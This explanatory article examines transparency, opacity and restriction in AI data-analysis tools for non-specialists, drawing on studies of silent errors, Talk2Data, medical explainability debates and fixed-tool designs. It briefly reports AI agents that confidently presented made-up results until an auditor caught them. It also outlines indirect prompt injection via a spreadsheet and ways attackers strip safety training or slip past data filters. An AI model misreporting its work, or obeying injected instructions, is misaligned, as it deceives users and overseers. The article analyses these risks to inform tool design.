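# Transparency and opacity as design choices in AI tools for non-specialists

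## What does it mean for an AI tool to be constrained, unrestricted, inspectable or opaque?

Many AI tools now let people ask for technical work in ordinary language and get back a finished product, such as a number, a chart, a filled spreadsheet or a report. Many users are *non-specialists*, meaning that they lack training in the technical method the tool applies, though they may know the subject very well. A ward nurse who asks which clinics have the longest waits may know more about waiting times than a statistician but be unable to tell whether the tool computed them correctly.

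The designer of an AI tool decides what it may do and how much of its work the user can see. A *constrained* tool is limited to operations, data or forms of output that the designer chose in advance. An *unrestricted* tool can write and run any code, or take any action, that seems useful for the task. A tool is *inspectable* if the user can open and examine its steps. It is *opaque* if it hides its steps or if that particular user cannot follow them. These choices matter a good deal in data analysis, because a user who sees only the result may be unable to tell whether an average is wrong.

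### Who the users are

In the United States, 45% of workers use AI for their job at least once a month, according to a survey of 38,375 adults reported in *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026). Some people hand over whole tasks to *agents*, AI systems that open files, run commands and change documents over many steps. One such agent is Codex, which OpenAI released for software developers in April 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to label each Codex user by their most frequent type of request, and found that use was growing faster among non-developers than among developers.

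OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* puts knowledge workers at about 20% of Codex users. In a given week, 72% of these workers produce files such as reports, memos and spreadsheets, and 46% have Codex write code. Data analysis was their fastest-growing task in June 2026, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). Three months later, OpenAI launched a data agent that connects to a company's databases and builds dashboards. OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) promises analysis "without writing queries" and quotes a customer, NTT DATA, whose sales staff now build their own dashboards.

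The Codex figures come from the company that sells it, and they group people by what they request, which only roughly indicates what they know. Some of these knowledge workers are surely trained analysts. Still, nearly half of a group whose main work is not programming now gets code from Codex every week, and usage logs cannot show how many of them can read it.

### From a plain request to a number

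A tool's *pipeline* is the sequence of steps that turns a request and some data into a result. In the common chat tools, it runs roughly as follows. The user uploads a file, and the tool reads the first several rows to identify the column names and data types, as UCCS's *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT* explains. The user then types a question, and a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, including program code) writes a short program, usually in Python. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot damage anything else, and produces a figure, a table or a chart. The model then writes a few sentences to report the result. Mistral AI's *Analyze data* describes much the same process for a rival product.

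The language model usually leaves all the arithmetic to Python, which adds correctly. The risk is in the earlier choices, such as which file and rows to use, what a column means, and how to define "average" or "late". A plain-language question rarely settles all of these, so the model makes the remaining choices as it writes the code.

### Restriction and visibility are separate choices

How much a tool can do doesn't determine whether users can see how it works. Two features of the same spreadsheet program show that a tightly limited tool can still be opaque.

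Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft Excel, is constrained and inspectable. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, it carries out requests with Excel's own features, such as formulas, charts and PivotTables (Excel's summary tables), and everything it makes stays editable. A user who doubts a total can click on the cell and read the formula. Users can also review Copilot's approach in plan mode before anything changes, and read the model's reasoning in a side pane.

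Excel's COPILOT function is also constrained, in some ways more tightly, but it is opaque. The user types a formula such as =COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100), and labels for the 99 cells appear in the sheet. According to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, the function has access only to the prompt, the cells the user refers to and data from the web. The user cannot find out how it got from a customer's comment to the label "negative". References for its web sources are "coming soon", and the same formula may return a different result next month. Microsoft advises against using the function for numerical calculations.

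ChatGPT's data analysis feature is inspectable and close to unrestricted. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* tells users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result. The model chooses the analysis and can write any Python for it, but the code cannot make requests to outside websites.

*More Than "Means to an End"* (Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictitious clinician, Art, who uses an AI system that is unrestricted and opaque. Art, who cannot program, asks the system to pull patient records from a hospital database and find out why some patients respond poorly to a cancer treatment. The system writes hundreds of lines of code and reports a model with strong predictive performance. Art cannot tell whether the effect is real or whether the system solved a subtly different problem, and spends several more weeks having experts review the code.

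Art had access to the code, and a data scientist would have called the tool inspectable, but it was opaque to Art. Opacity in this sense depends on the user as well as the tool, so ChatGPT's data analysis also becomes opaque when the user cannot read Python. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that such tools lack transparency designed for the user. They propose *intermediate artifacts*, which are short, readable representations of an analytical choice that the user can review and change before the final result.

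Across the market, an agent's restrictions also do not reliably indicate how much of its work a user can see. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents. Ten displayed a detailed *trace*, the record of steps that an agent shows its user. Six gave only a summary of the reasoning, and twelve either offered no monitoring of use or only notified users when they hit a limit. Agents for business workflows tended to have a more constrained set of actions, but for many of them the researchers could not establish whether a customer can follow an individual run. The researchers worked from public documents up to the end of 2025 and did not test the products, so some of these agents may show more than their makers say.

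### What a tool can show

Even people who build AI systems use "transparency" to mean different things. The builders of multi-agent systems quoted in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) used it for displays of what the agents are doing, ways to evaluate the output, and logs that let someone reconstruct a failure. A promise of transparency could therefore refer to any row of the table below, including some that a lay user will never encounter.

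| What can be shown | What it consists of | Does a lay user meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model internals | The numbers inside the language model that determine its output | No. Researchers study them with specialised methods |
| Training data | The material from which the model learned | No |
| Executed code | The program that ran on the user's data | Yes, in tools such as ChatGPT's data analysis, though many cannot read it |
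| Steps and assumptions | The file, rows, time period and definitions behind the result | Sometimes, and often only on request |
| Written reasoning | Text the model produces on the way to its answer | Often, in full or as a summary |
| Sources | The documents, web pages or tables behind a claim | Often, though not yet in Excel's COPILOT function |
| Confidence | An estimate of how likely the result is to be right | Rarely |

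The word "confidence" can mislead here because it also has a statistical meaning. A confidence interval around an average shows how much the average might change with a different sample, but it doesn't show whether the tool averaged the right rows.

The row on steps and assumptions matters most for checking an analysis. OpenAI's *Using the Data plugin in ChatGPT Work and Codex* recommends that users check the source, time period, filters and metric definition before relying on a result, and all four belong in that row. The advice is sound, but users need to know enough to follow it.

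Much of what a lay user reads is an *explanation*, an account of how or why the tool reached its result. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the tool did. The model can write a fluent account of its method even if that account is inaccurate, so faithfulness has to be checked separately.

### Trust, reliance and silent errors

*Trust* is an attitude, the user's expectation that the tool will help when the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting or rejecting what the tool produces. Theories of trust in automation connect the two, but one can occur without the other. For example, a clerk with an hour to a deadline may accept a figure from a tool they distrust.

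*Appropriate reliance* means accepting the tool's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, while *overreliance* means accepting outputs that are wrong. Users can't achieve appropriate reliance with a fixed level of trust. Someone who accepts every output will be right exactly as often as the tool is, and someone who rejects every output gets no benefit from it.

Appropriate reliance is hard in data analysis because of *silent errors*, mistakes that produce a plausible result and no warning. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly verifies its own plan, scored zero on a benchmark task. In 405 of them, about 70%, the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. That is nearly four in ten of the 1,054 tasks in the three benchmarks. These figures come from one agent running on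 one model, on tasks chosen to be difficult, and everyday requests may well go better. In one example from the paper, an agent asked to set two top-five rankings side by side paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows.

Missing values also cause errors. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) evaluated freely downloadable models on preparing data from a long-running survey. The weakest model coded a set of missing income values as 1 instead of −1. Its scripts ran without warnings and the variables looked well formed. The error showed up only in a cell-by-cell comparison with a correct dataset, which someone asking a new question would not have. The best model's data gave exactly the right results in all the regressions the researchers re-ran, so better models do make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining ones are no easier to see.

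### A worked example

In an invented example, an office manager has a file of twenty flights, ten for each of two carriers, and asks an AI tool which carrier has the shorter average delay. Carrier A flew eight flights, with a mean delay of 20 minutes, and cancelled the other two. The file records the delay of a cancelled flight as 0. Carrier B flew all ten, with a mean delay of 18 minutes.

If the zeros count, Carrier A's average is (8 × 20 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 16 minutes, and A looks better than B. If they are left out, the average is (8 × 20) / 8 = 20 minutes, and B is better. Suppose the tool counts the zeros.

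The answer alone, "Carrier A, 16 minutes against 18", gives the manager a ranking and two believable figures. Nothing in it suggests a cancellation. Accepting the answer would be overreliance, but it would be hard to blame anyone for it.

Suppose the tool also adds a sentence of explanation: "I averaged the delays for each carrier and compared them." This accurately describes what the tool did. The manager learns that the tool used a mean, and could object that the share of late flights would be a better measure, but still does not learn about the zeros. A sentence can include that kind of information. *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (Al Awad, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype called Talk2Data, and a sample answer from it starts by mentioning that the tool filtered out cancelled flights.

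Suppose instead that the tool displays its code, which comes down to one line:

`flights.groupby("carrier")["delay"].mean()`

This line groups the flights by carrier and averages the delay column, and a programmer would find nothing wrong with it. It would have given the right answer if the file had left the delay blank for cancelled flights, because pandas, the Python library it uses, skips blanks when it takes a mean. To spot the mistake, a reader has to know how the file records cancellations. A careful analyst might look that up, but the manager, looking at a line of Python, has no reason to think of it.

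Finally, suppose the tool adds a line under its answer: "Carrier A's average counts two cancelled flights as 0 minutes late." Anyone who books travel can see, without knowing Python, that a cancelled flight should not count as on time. The manager can ask for the average again without the zeros, which reverses the ranking. The manager might also decide that average delay is the wrong measure, because a cancellation can delay a traveller by a whole day.

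The line is short, but the tool has to choose it from many other true statements about the analysis, such as that the file has twenty rows and gives delays in minutes. It also has to detect the problem, and a model that has read only the first few rows of the file may not have seen a cancelled flight.

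## What are the arguments for each design?

Researchers who build analysis tools disagree about whether to give non-specialists transparent or opaque ones. Al Awad and colleagues, who made the Talk2Data prototype, argue that "constrained but safe execution is preferable to unrestricted but opaque pipelines", especially for non-technical users, who may not notice silent errors.

Restricting what a tool can do and showing its steps are separate design choices. A designer could display every step of an unrestricted tool or hide the steps of a restricted one, so an argument for restricting a tool doesn't automatically support showing its steps, or vice versa.

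### How Talk2Data works

Talk2Data answers typed or spoken questions about a table. It first creates a summary containing the column names and types, a few sample rows, the range of each numeric column and typical values for the others. The language model receives this summary with the question, so it can match a phrase like "GPA four" to a column called GPA4. If the program cannot read the file, it stops and tells the user.

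A router, which is a prompt asking the language model to classify the request, then chooses between code and conversation. "What columns are there?" gets a conversational reply, while a request for a distribution gets code. Ambiguous requests default to conversation, and the tool asks the user to say more.

If the router chooses code, the model writes a short Python script that should refer only to columns in the summary. The script runs in a sandbox that permits a fixed list of libraries (collections of ready-made functions). The sandbox blocks access to files, the operating system and the network, and stops anything that runs too long. The user sees the result and the code, or a plain-language explanation if the code failed.

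If the router chooses conversation, no code runs. The model writes a few plain sentences, and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. In one sample exchange, a user asks how the tool computed on-time rates, and the reply mentions that flights up to 15 minutes late counted as on time. A traveller who knows no Python could object to that definition, provided the reply accurately describes what the code did.

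### Forty-eight tasks

Al Awad and colleagues tried 16 requests on each of three public datasets, which covered 144,000 products, 1,000 students' scores and about seven million US flights. Of the 48 requests, 26 asked for a chart, 13 for a statistic or similar result and 9 for an explanation. They ran each request once on each of five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model. The smallest, which has about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers (1.5B), got 30 requests right. The 7B model and the largest, at 32B, each got 46 right, and the 14B model got 47.

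The 7B model failed on two requests. One was for a principal-component plot, which condenses many columns into two so that similar rows appear close together. It failed because the sandbox blocked an import the code needed. The other was a clear request for a plot, but the tool misrouted it and asked the user a question instead of making the plot.

The 32B model failed twice, both times because the sandbox blocked its ambitious code. The 14B model failed once, also with an execution error. Sandbox restrictions may therefore account for a growing share of such a tool's failures as models improve.

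The five models failed in 29 of 240 runs. The researchers attributed every failure to routing or execution and recorded no plausible wrong numbers. DS-STAR, by contrast, often made silent errors on its much harder benchmarks. The Talk2Data requests may have been too easy to produce silent errors, or the researchers, who judged the answers by hand and without blinding, may have missed some. Either way, the test can't show that the design protects anyone from silent errors, which was the reason for preferring it.

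The sample is also small. If the 48 tasks were a random sample of what people ask, 46 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 86% to 99%. The data was mostly clean, and no users took part.

### The argument from trust

Al Awad and colleagues argue that people will trust a tool more if they can see and verify the code behind a result. They expect the sandbox to increase this trust. They also want the tool to explain its errors and limits so that users form realistic expectations.

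The researchers favour restriction because non-technical users may not notice silent errors, yet they give those same users Python to check. Someone who can't tell that an average is wrong will rarely find the mistake in the line of code that computed it. The prompt also includes an instruction to leave out comments, the plain-language notes that programmers add to code, which are the part a lay reader could most easily follow.

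Still, code can sometimes help a reader who has never programmed. Sarkar (2023), in *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming*, reprints the code that a model wrote for the question "How many super bowls has New Orleans won". The code counted the rows in which the column "Host City" was New Orleans, which gives the number of Super Bowls played in the city, not the number its team won. A football fan might well notice this mistake because the column name is in ordinary words, a clue that was missing from the code in the flight example.

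Sarkar also observes that spreadsheet users trust a total when they see that it comes from SUM, a function that a company such as Microsoft has written and checked. They have good reason to trust the addition, but the total will still be wrong if the formula includes the wrong cells.

Talk2Data's sandbox has a similar limit. It stops code that would delete a file or send data to a stranger, but it doesn't stop code that counts cancelled flights as punctual when computing an average. A user who hears that a tool is "safe" may take this to mean that its answers are right. Some systems do check the analysis, and the one that Yan and colleagues built made about 29% fewer silent errors than DS-STAR on the same tasks.

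### The arguments from usability and inclusivity

Talk2Data should be easy to start using because people ask in their own words and can follow up with "now color by gender" without repeating the original question. The model takes 1.15 to 1.64 seconds on average, excluding speech recognition and running the code, which took almost four seconds on the flight data. But none of this convenience depends on restricting the tool or displaying its code. An opaque, unrestricted tool could support the same conversation, and it might also draw the principal-component plot.

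Clarifying questions may be the most useful feature for a lay user, but the benchmark could count them as failures. The researchers recorded 17 routing mistakes for the smallest model, which often asked for clarification or proposed a way to proceed when it should have written code. The requests it received may have been clear enough to answer without a question. But the office manager in the flight example would have avoided the error if a tool had asked whether a cancelled flight counts as on time.

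The argument from inclusivity is that speech and conversation open up data analysis to people whom existing tools serve badly, such as managers and students who can't program and blind users who can't see a chart. But the researchers tested only typed requests, so the results don't show how the tool copes with accents or background noise. They call for studies with non-technical people and screen-reader users. Many of the people who would gain most from spoken answers couldn't easily question them, because they would gain least from seeing the Python on a screen.

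### What displayed code is still good for

Talk2Data's visible refusals are a point in its favor even if lay users never read the code. Someone who asks for a principal-component plot and gets an error message knows that there is no plot and can ask a colleague for help.

Displayed code also makes an analysis reproducible, because an analyst can save the code and run it again on the same data, normally with the same result. Saving only the question is not enough, because *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a model's output can differ even between runs with the same settings. That study used one task and one dataset, and its models couldn't revise their code. A reproducible analysis can still be wrong. For example, code that counts cancelled flights as punctual will repeat that error on every run.

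The greatest benefit of transparency is that someone else can check the work. The office manager could send the code to an analyst or another AI system. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents carry out 4,946 complete analyses and gave an AI auditor the full record of each, including code and intermediate outputs. The auditor rejected about a third of them. In pilot runs, some agents had confidently reported results they had made up, and the auditor needed the record to compare the reported numbers with the computed ones.

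This kind of checking requires a record that a competent person or program can open, but the user doesn't have to read it. The checking also works for unrestricted tools.

### The case for opacity: people want correct answers

Most people who ask for an average want only the result. Sivaraman and colleagues favour involving users, but they acknowledge that a complex black box (a system whose workings are hidden) might save a non-specialist the most time if it gives the correct answer, and that its developers could check its methods so that users don't have to.

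Studies of public attitudes give some support to transparency. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Non-experts valued AI systems they could interpret, especially for decisions with high stakes or scarce resources, but they put accuracy first.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy in two healthcare scenarios but valued explainability at least as much in two scenarios outside healthcare.

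People also tolerate a lot of error in their own work. Sarkar notes that non-programmers often use incorrect or incomplete code if it does part of the job, and correct the rest by hand. An office manager who needs a rough figure by noon may reasonably skip the code.

The best reply is that the jurors were comparing systems and were told how accurate each one was. Someone looking at a new answer from a data tool doesn't know whether it is accurate, and preferring accuracy doesn't help them recognise it.

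Some questions also have no single correct answer. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate. In one task, the agents tested whether Americans who watch more television news have policy positions that match their ideology more closely. Even among the analyses that passed the audit, the estimates ran in opposite directions because the agents had chosen different control variables, statistical methods and ways of combining election years.

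Instructions also affected the conclusions. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were explicitly encouraged to search for supporting results. The share that judged the hypothesis supported differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, with no other encouragement, made a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that prior beliefs had a stronger effect, and agents with opposing beliefs often reported opposing conclusions from the same data.

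A manager who types "show that the new schedule reduced delays" may get a different answer from one who asks whether it did. An opaque tool would give neither manager any sign that the wording had affected the answer. This problem hardly arises when someone wants the total of last month's invoices, so the case for a well-tested opaque tool is much stronger for that kind of task.

### Testing instead of explaining

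The argument for tested black boxes is most developed in medicine. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI has to be explainable. They identify Alex London as a leading opponent of requiring explainability.

London argued in 2019 that doctors know little about the causes of many diseases and routinely make decisions they can't fully explain. London also argued that careful testing is often a better guide than the theory behind a treatment, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk. Other writers add that doctors prescribe acetaminophen (paracetamol) and many antidepressants without fully knowing how they work. Plausible explanations can also be wrong. For decades, surgeons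 performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, gives the name "Validation View" to the position that a clinician may use an opaque system's output if the system has passed the tests used in medicine for drugs and devices. *Lost in digitalization* (2026) calls a similar argument "proof is in the pudding". Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends the related view that scientific researchers can take appropriate responsibility for an AI system even if they don't know how it produces its outputs.

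Critics reply that the results of a drug trial often carry over to ordinary practice, whereas an AI model that works in one hospital can fail in the next. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many images because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures reflect the quality of the model and its training data. Outsiders can discover these problems if the developer is open about how it built and tested the model, even without explanations of individual outputs.

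Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, prefer to compare medical AI with radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because a complex device can fail in ways that its operator needs to control. They also argue that developers need not choose between testing a model and explaining it, and that an explanation might expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

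Holm focuses on the person who has to justify the decision. Suppose an accurate but opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. The doctor can tell the patient that the system is usually right, but not why this treatment is better than a milder one. Holm concludes that validation isn't enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. A manager who presents an AI tool's figures to a board may face a similar problem, though usually with less at stake.

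The medical debate is mainly about models that even their designers can't fully understand. Making such a model explainable may reduce its accuracy, though some researchers dispute that there has to be a trade-off. In a data-analysis tool, the language model is just as hard to understand, but it writes a program that people can read, and displaying the program doesn't make the answer less accurate. London's argument is a good reason not to sacrifice accuracy for an explanation, but it doesn't justify hiding the code.

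The drug comparison has another weakness. Regulators approve a particular drug for particular conditions, whereas an unrestricted analysis tool writes a new program for each request, often for data its developers have never seen. The developers can measure how often the tool is right on average, but a user can't tell from that average which answers are wrong. If a tool answers 96% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, someone who asks twenty questions has a better than even chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

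A tool that does one narrow job is easier to test, so the Validation View supports constrained opaque tools more strongly than unrestricted ones. For example, a user of Excel's COPILOT function could estimate its error rate on their own data, without programming, by labeling fifty customer comments by hand and comparing those labels with the function's.

### The costs of detail and restriction

Reading about a tool's work takes time. Hamilton Mann, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, argues that unnecessary transparency can overwhelm or confuse people, and compares it to expecting drivers to understand their engines. Mann is referring to tools like song recommendations and autocorrect, and wants more explanation where mistakes could cause serious harm. The comparison works less well for data analysis, because a manager may not notice that an average is wrong, while a driver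 will notice arriving in the wrong town.

Even so, Sivaraman and colleagues accept that people rarely have time to review everything an agent does, and that inexperienced users may not know which steps deserve attention. One solution is to make details available without requiring everyone to read them. Flash Fill, an Excel feature that works out how to transform text from a few examples, moved in this direction. It originally hid the programs it generated, but Sarkar reports that a later version sometimes showed users the formulas to help them understand, verify and debug the results.

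Restrictions have a more obvious drawback, because they can rule out the task the user needs. Talk2Data can't use outside services or combine separate datasets, and people who run into such limits may switch to an unrestricted tool. Its designers could add principal-component analysis to the permitted list, but they can't anticipate every useful request. A less restricted tool can still show its code, however, as ChatGPT's data analysis feature does. The need for a more powerful tool is therefore a good argument against a tight sandbox, but not against displaying the code.

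### Attackers and imitators

Secrecy can also protect people. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) examines language models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers inside the model), the training data and the training pipeline. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safety training. Open data can reveal which languages are rare in the safety training, and harmful requests in less common languages are more likely to succeed. An attacker who knows how the developer filters training data can also write malicious text to get past the filter.

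Such weaknesses are hard to repair because quick fixes to a model are unreliable, retraining is expensive, and a developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

Openness also brings fewer benefits for AI models than for ordinary software. Anyone can rebuild some open-source programs and check that the result matches the version they use. Training a large model twice on the same data normally produces different weights, so outsiders can't use this check to confirm that a published model came from the published data, and they still have to trust the developer. But Zingg and colleagues note that openness lets reviewers search the pipeline's code for malicious parts and lets regulators check how the developer trained the model.

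Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, because rivals can learn from a published pipeline and build on it. Zingg and colleagues regard this as a public benefit because it could spread power beyond a few companies, but a company that paid for the research may disagree. Publishing training data can also expose developers to lawsuits over copyrighted or personal material.

These are serious reasons for caution about publishing a model, but they have little to do with what a lay user needs to see. The office manager can learn that an average includes two cancelled flights without seeing any weights or training data, and a line of code that averages a column is not a trade secret. The security argument does apply to some parts of a tool. Some evidence suggests that knowing a model's guardrails (its built-in safety controls) makes attacks more successful, so a developer may have good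 reason to keep those private.

Security is also a strong argument for restriction. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or a spreadsheet. If a spreadsheet contained such instructions to send its contents to the attacker, Talk2Data's model might write code to do so, but the sandbox would block that code from accessing the network.

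### When user involvement matters most

Sivaraman and colleagues propose a way to decide which tasks need the user's involvement. They argue involvement matters most when the problem is unclear, when expert intuition should shape the analysis, or when the credibility of the result depends on the method.

HACHI, an AI system that builds predictive models from concepts it identifies in clinical notes, illustrates the value of expert intuition. One project aimed to help emergency doctors decide which patients to test for traumatic brain injury. The system shows its concepts to clinicians, and the project team noticed that one of the most influential was "brain bleed". Information about a bleed became available only after the diagnostic test that the model was meant to predict. The team removed the affected cases and started again. If the team had only measured accuracy on the original notes,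 the leaked information could have made the flawed model look excellent.

The team later found that the model performed much better at one hospital campus than at another, and adjusted it to make the results fairer. Accuracy tests couldn't settle how much fairness should count, because that was a value judgement. Each round of review took only one to two hours. The people who reported these examples helped build the system, and they acknowledge that it is still hard to measure how much such involvement improves an analysis.

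On this view, a tool can remain opaque for many routine tasks. Someone who wants all the dates in a spreadsheet in the same format knows what the result should look like and can scan the column to check it. A study meant for publication calls for transparency, because other researchers need to know how its authors reached their conclusions.

The question about the average flight delay is harder to classify, because the office manager thought it was clear and would have had no reason to ask to be more involved. A tool that consults its users only about unclear problems therefore needs to recognise some of those problems before the users do.

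## How do restrictions make a tool's work checkable, and what do they cost?

A tool has less need to detect an ambiguity if its designer anticipated it. Suppose the office manager's tool could compute average delays only through a fixed operation with three inputs: the column to average, the column to group by, and how to treat cancelled flights. The operation wouldn't run until the tool had filled in the third input, and the manager could see that choice without reading Python. But this works only because the designer thought of cancellations.

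Particle physicists have built many AI agents with restrictions like this, because their calculations have many steps and a wrong result can look plausible. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) sorts 31 such systems by what the agent can produce. The users are physicists, many of whom read code, but tools for non-specialists use the same kinds of restrictions.

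### From free-form code to fixed operations

| Arrangement | What the agent writes | What the designer can validate in advance | What someone must check on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form code | Any program or command | Little beyond the existing software that the code uses | The whole program |
| Structured handoffs | Any program, with a fixed format for passing work between stages | The format | The program at each stage, and whether it matches the handoff |
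| Fixed software | Settings, commands or a short program in a small language | The software that does the calculation | The settings, and whether they suit the question |
| Callable tools | A request to run a named operation with certain inputs | The operation and the rules for its inputs | The choice of operation, its inputs and how the operations fit together |

Twelve of the 31 systems use free-form code. Their designers can supply literature, instructions and worked examples, but the agent still writes a new program each time. With structured handoffs, one agent might fill in a form listing the rows and the measure, and another might write code from it. Software can check that the form is complete, but not that the code follows it.

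Each tool a model can call has a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the inputs it accepts. In a *valid-by-rejection* system, software checks each request after the model writes it and returns an error if the request breaks the schema, for example by leaving out an input. In a *valid-by-construction* system, the software running the model prevents it from writing a request that breaks the schema. Rejection wastes some attempts, while construction works only if the company hosting the model supports it.

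The only two systems listed as valid by construction come from Menzo's own group. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026) explain in *HEPTAPOD* that one of them checks requests afterwards instead of relying on the stricter method. This makes little difference to the user, because both methods guarantee only the form of a request.

### The debt left by free-form code

HEPTAPOD lets a language model run a chain of physics programs, partly through fixed tools and partly through code that it writes as needed. According to Menzo and colleagues, this code carries a "verification debt". Developers can validate a fixed tool once, but someone has to check newly written code on every run. If validating a tool takes eight hours and checking a script takes twenty minutes, the tool saves time after about 24 runs. An office manager who can't read Python can't check the script at all, so a fixed tool may be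 worth building for them even if it runs only a few times.

Narrowing an agent's interface doesn't remove the debt if the agent can still write any code. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each agent had either its usual tools, a command line with a few tools for reading files, or a single tool that runs code. The agents attempted 93 computing tasks and 100 repairs to existing software, three times under each condition.

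Compared with the cheaper alternative, the single tool changed success rates by less than three percentage points. It cut costs by 25% for Claude Code on computing tasks and by 20% for Codex on repairs. The 7% saving for Codex on computing tasks and the 14% increase for Claude Code on repairs were not statistically significant.

The savings are real, but the work may have become harder to check. On repairs, Codex combined several lookups into one script and made 17.1 tool calls per run instead of 22.9. Both agents also had to edit files through scripts instead of a dedicated editing tool. A log entry that names the file and the changed line is easier for a reviewer to understand than a script that makes the same change.

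### Guiding the user through fixed stages

In *From Intent to AI Pipelines*, Ali, Galasso-Carbonnel and Sahraoui (2026) describe DDAP, a tool they designed for scientists who don't know machine learning. It asks about the problem and the data, then about the available computers. It then proposes five pipelines with their pros and cons, and finally writes the code. It resembles a structured handoff because it saves a document after each stage for later stages to use. A biologist could read and correct the problem definition, but nobody has validated the code in advance.

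The researchers used DDAP to rebuild models from published studies and compared its best pipeline with the experts' results. Scores could be compared on six tasks. DDAP did better than expert models from 2009, 2014 and 2018, and worse than those from 2020, 2023 and 2024, so newer methods may explain its better results just as well as the guided stages do. For example, DDAP correctly forecast the direction of the Istanbul stock market 79% of the time, compared with 68% for the 2014 model, but it used a transformer, a type of neural network that didn't exist in 2014.

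Some results were close. DDAP scored 0.94 against 0.97 at identifying crop pests in photographs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it scored 0.001 against 0.59 at grouping product listings by their titles. The researchers could see this failure because they had the correct groups to compare with. A shop owner grouping products for the first time would not have them. A suspiciously good result can be as hard to judge. DDAP's average error on one Parkinson's symptom score was 0.30 points, one-fifteenth of the experts' 4.50, and a careful analyst would first look for leaked information like that found by HACHI's team.

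No scientists without AI training took part. The researchers played the users and took their answers from the published papers, which already contained a well-defined question. They also didn't run the same language model without the stages, so the comparison can't show how much the guidance helped.

### A small language that people can read

*TempoQL* (Ma, Boyce and colleagues, 2025) presents a query language only for extracting events over time from health records. A user can type a request in ordinary words, and a language model translates it into a TempoQL query. The user can edit the query before fixed software runs it.

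One of their queries is `exists aki_outcome after semaglutide_rx`. It checks whether a patient had an acute kidney injury after a prescription for semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug. A doctor who has never programmed could notice that "after" might mean five years later. The researchers limited the period to 90 days and excluded patients with earlier kidney injuries, which left three cases.

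To test how well a model writes TempoQL, they described 12 types of query to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked it to write each one ten times in TempoQL and ten times in SQL, the standard database language. The prompts explained both languages and gave examples.

| Language | Correct result | Wrong result, no error | Failed to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempoQL | 81.5% | 1.7% | 16.8% |
| SQL | 31.9% | 35.3% | 32.8% |

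The model was about 2.5 times more likely to get the right result in TempoQL, even though its only information about the language came from the prompt. The difference in silent errors was much larger. Among the queries that returned a result, about 2% were wrong in TempoQL and more than half were wrong in SQL. Many of the SQL mistakes came from unnecessary filters and joins (instructions that combine tables). A simpler language leaves fewer opportunities for these mistakes.

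TempoQL's developers chose the query types and tested only one model, from 2025. Newer models may write much better SQL. The developers have not yet tested whether users find TempoQL easier to check, although its queries were on average about a sixth as long as the SQL versions.

TempoQL covers only data extraction, and a readable query can still leave data out. For example, a database may store the same measurement under both "Respiratory Rate" and "Resp Rate". A query that names only one looks fine but misses the values stored under the other. Sivaraman and colleagues call such gaps "unknown unknowns" and suggest asking the AI to propose alternatives to its own query.

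The developers ran into a related problem themselves. They had filled in missing discharge times with a default value and noticed the effect only when a model performed badly on one of three hospital datasets. The queries helped them trace the cause because they had described the preparation of all three datasets in the same language.

### When should an operation become a fixed tool?

Menzo and colleagues build a tool for an operation that meets one or more of five criteria:

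- It recurs across many analyses.
- Its inputs and outputs have a stable format.
- A reader can tell from the request alone whether it is correct.
- It runs outside software that is awkward to configure.
- Its result has to be identical on every run.

Averaging delays by carrier would qualify because every airline report needs it, but a one-off chart would not, because its designer can't know in advance what it should look like.

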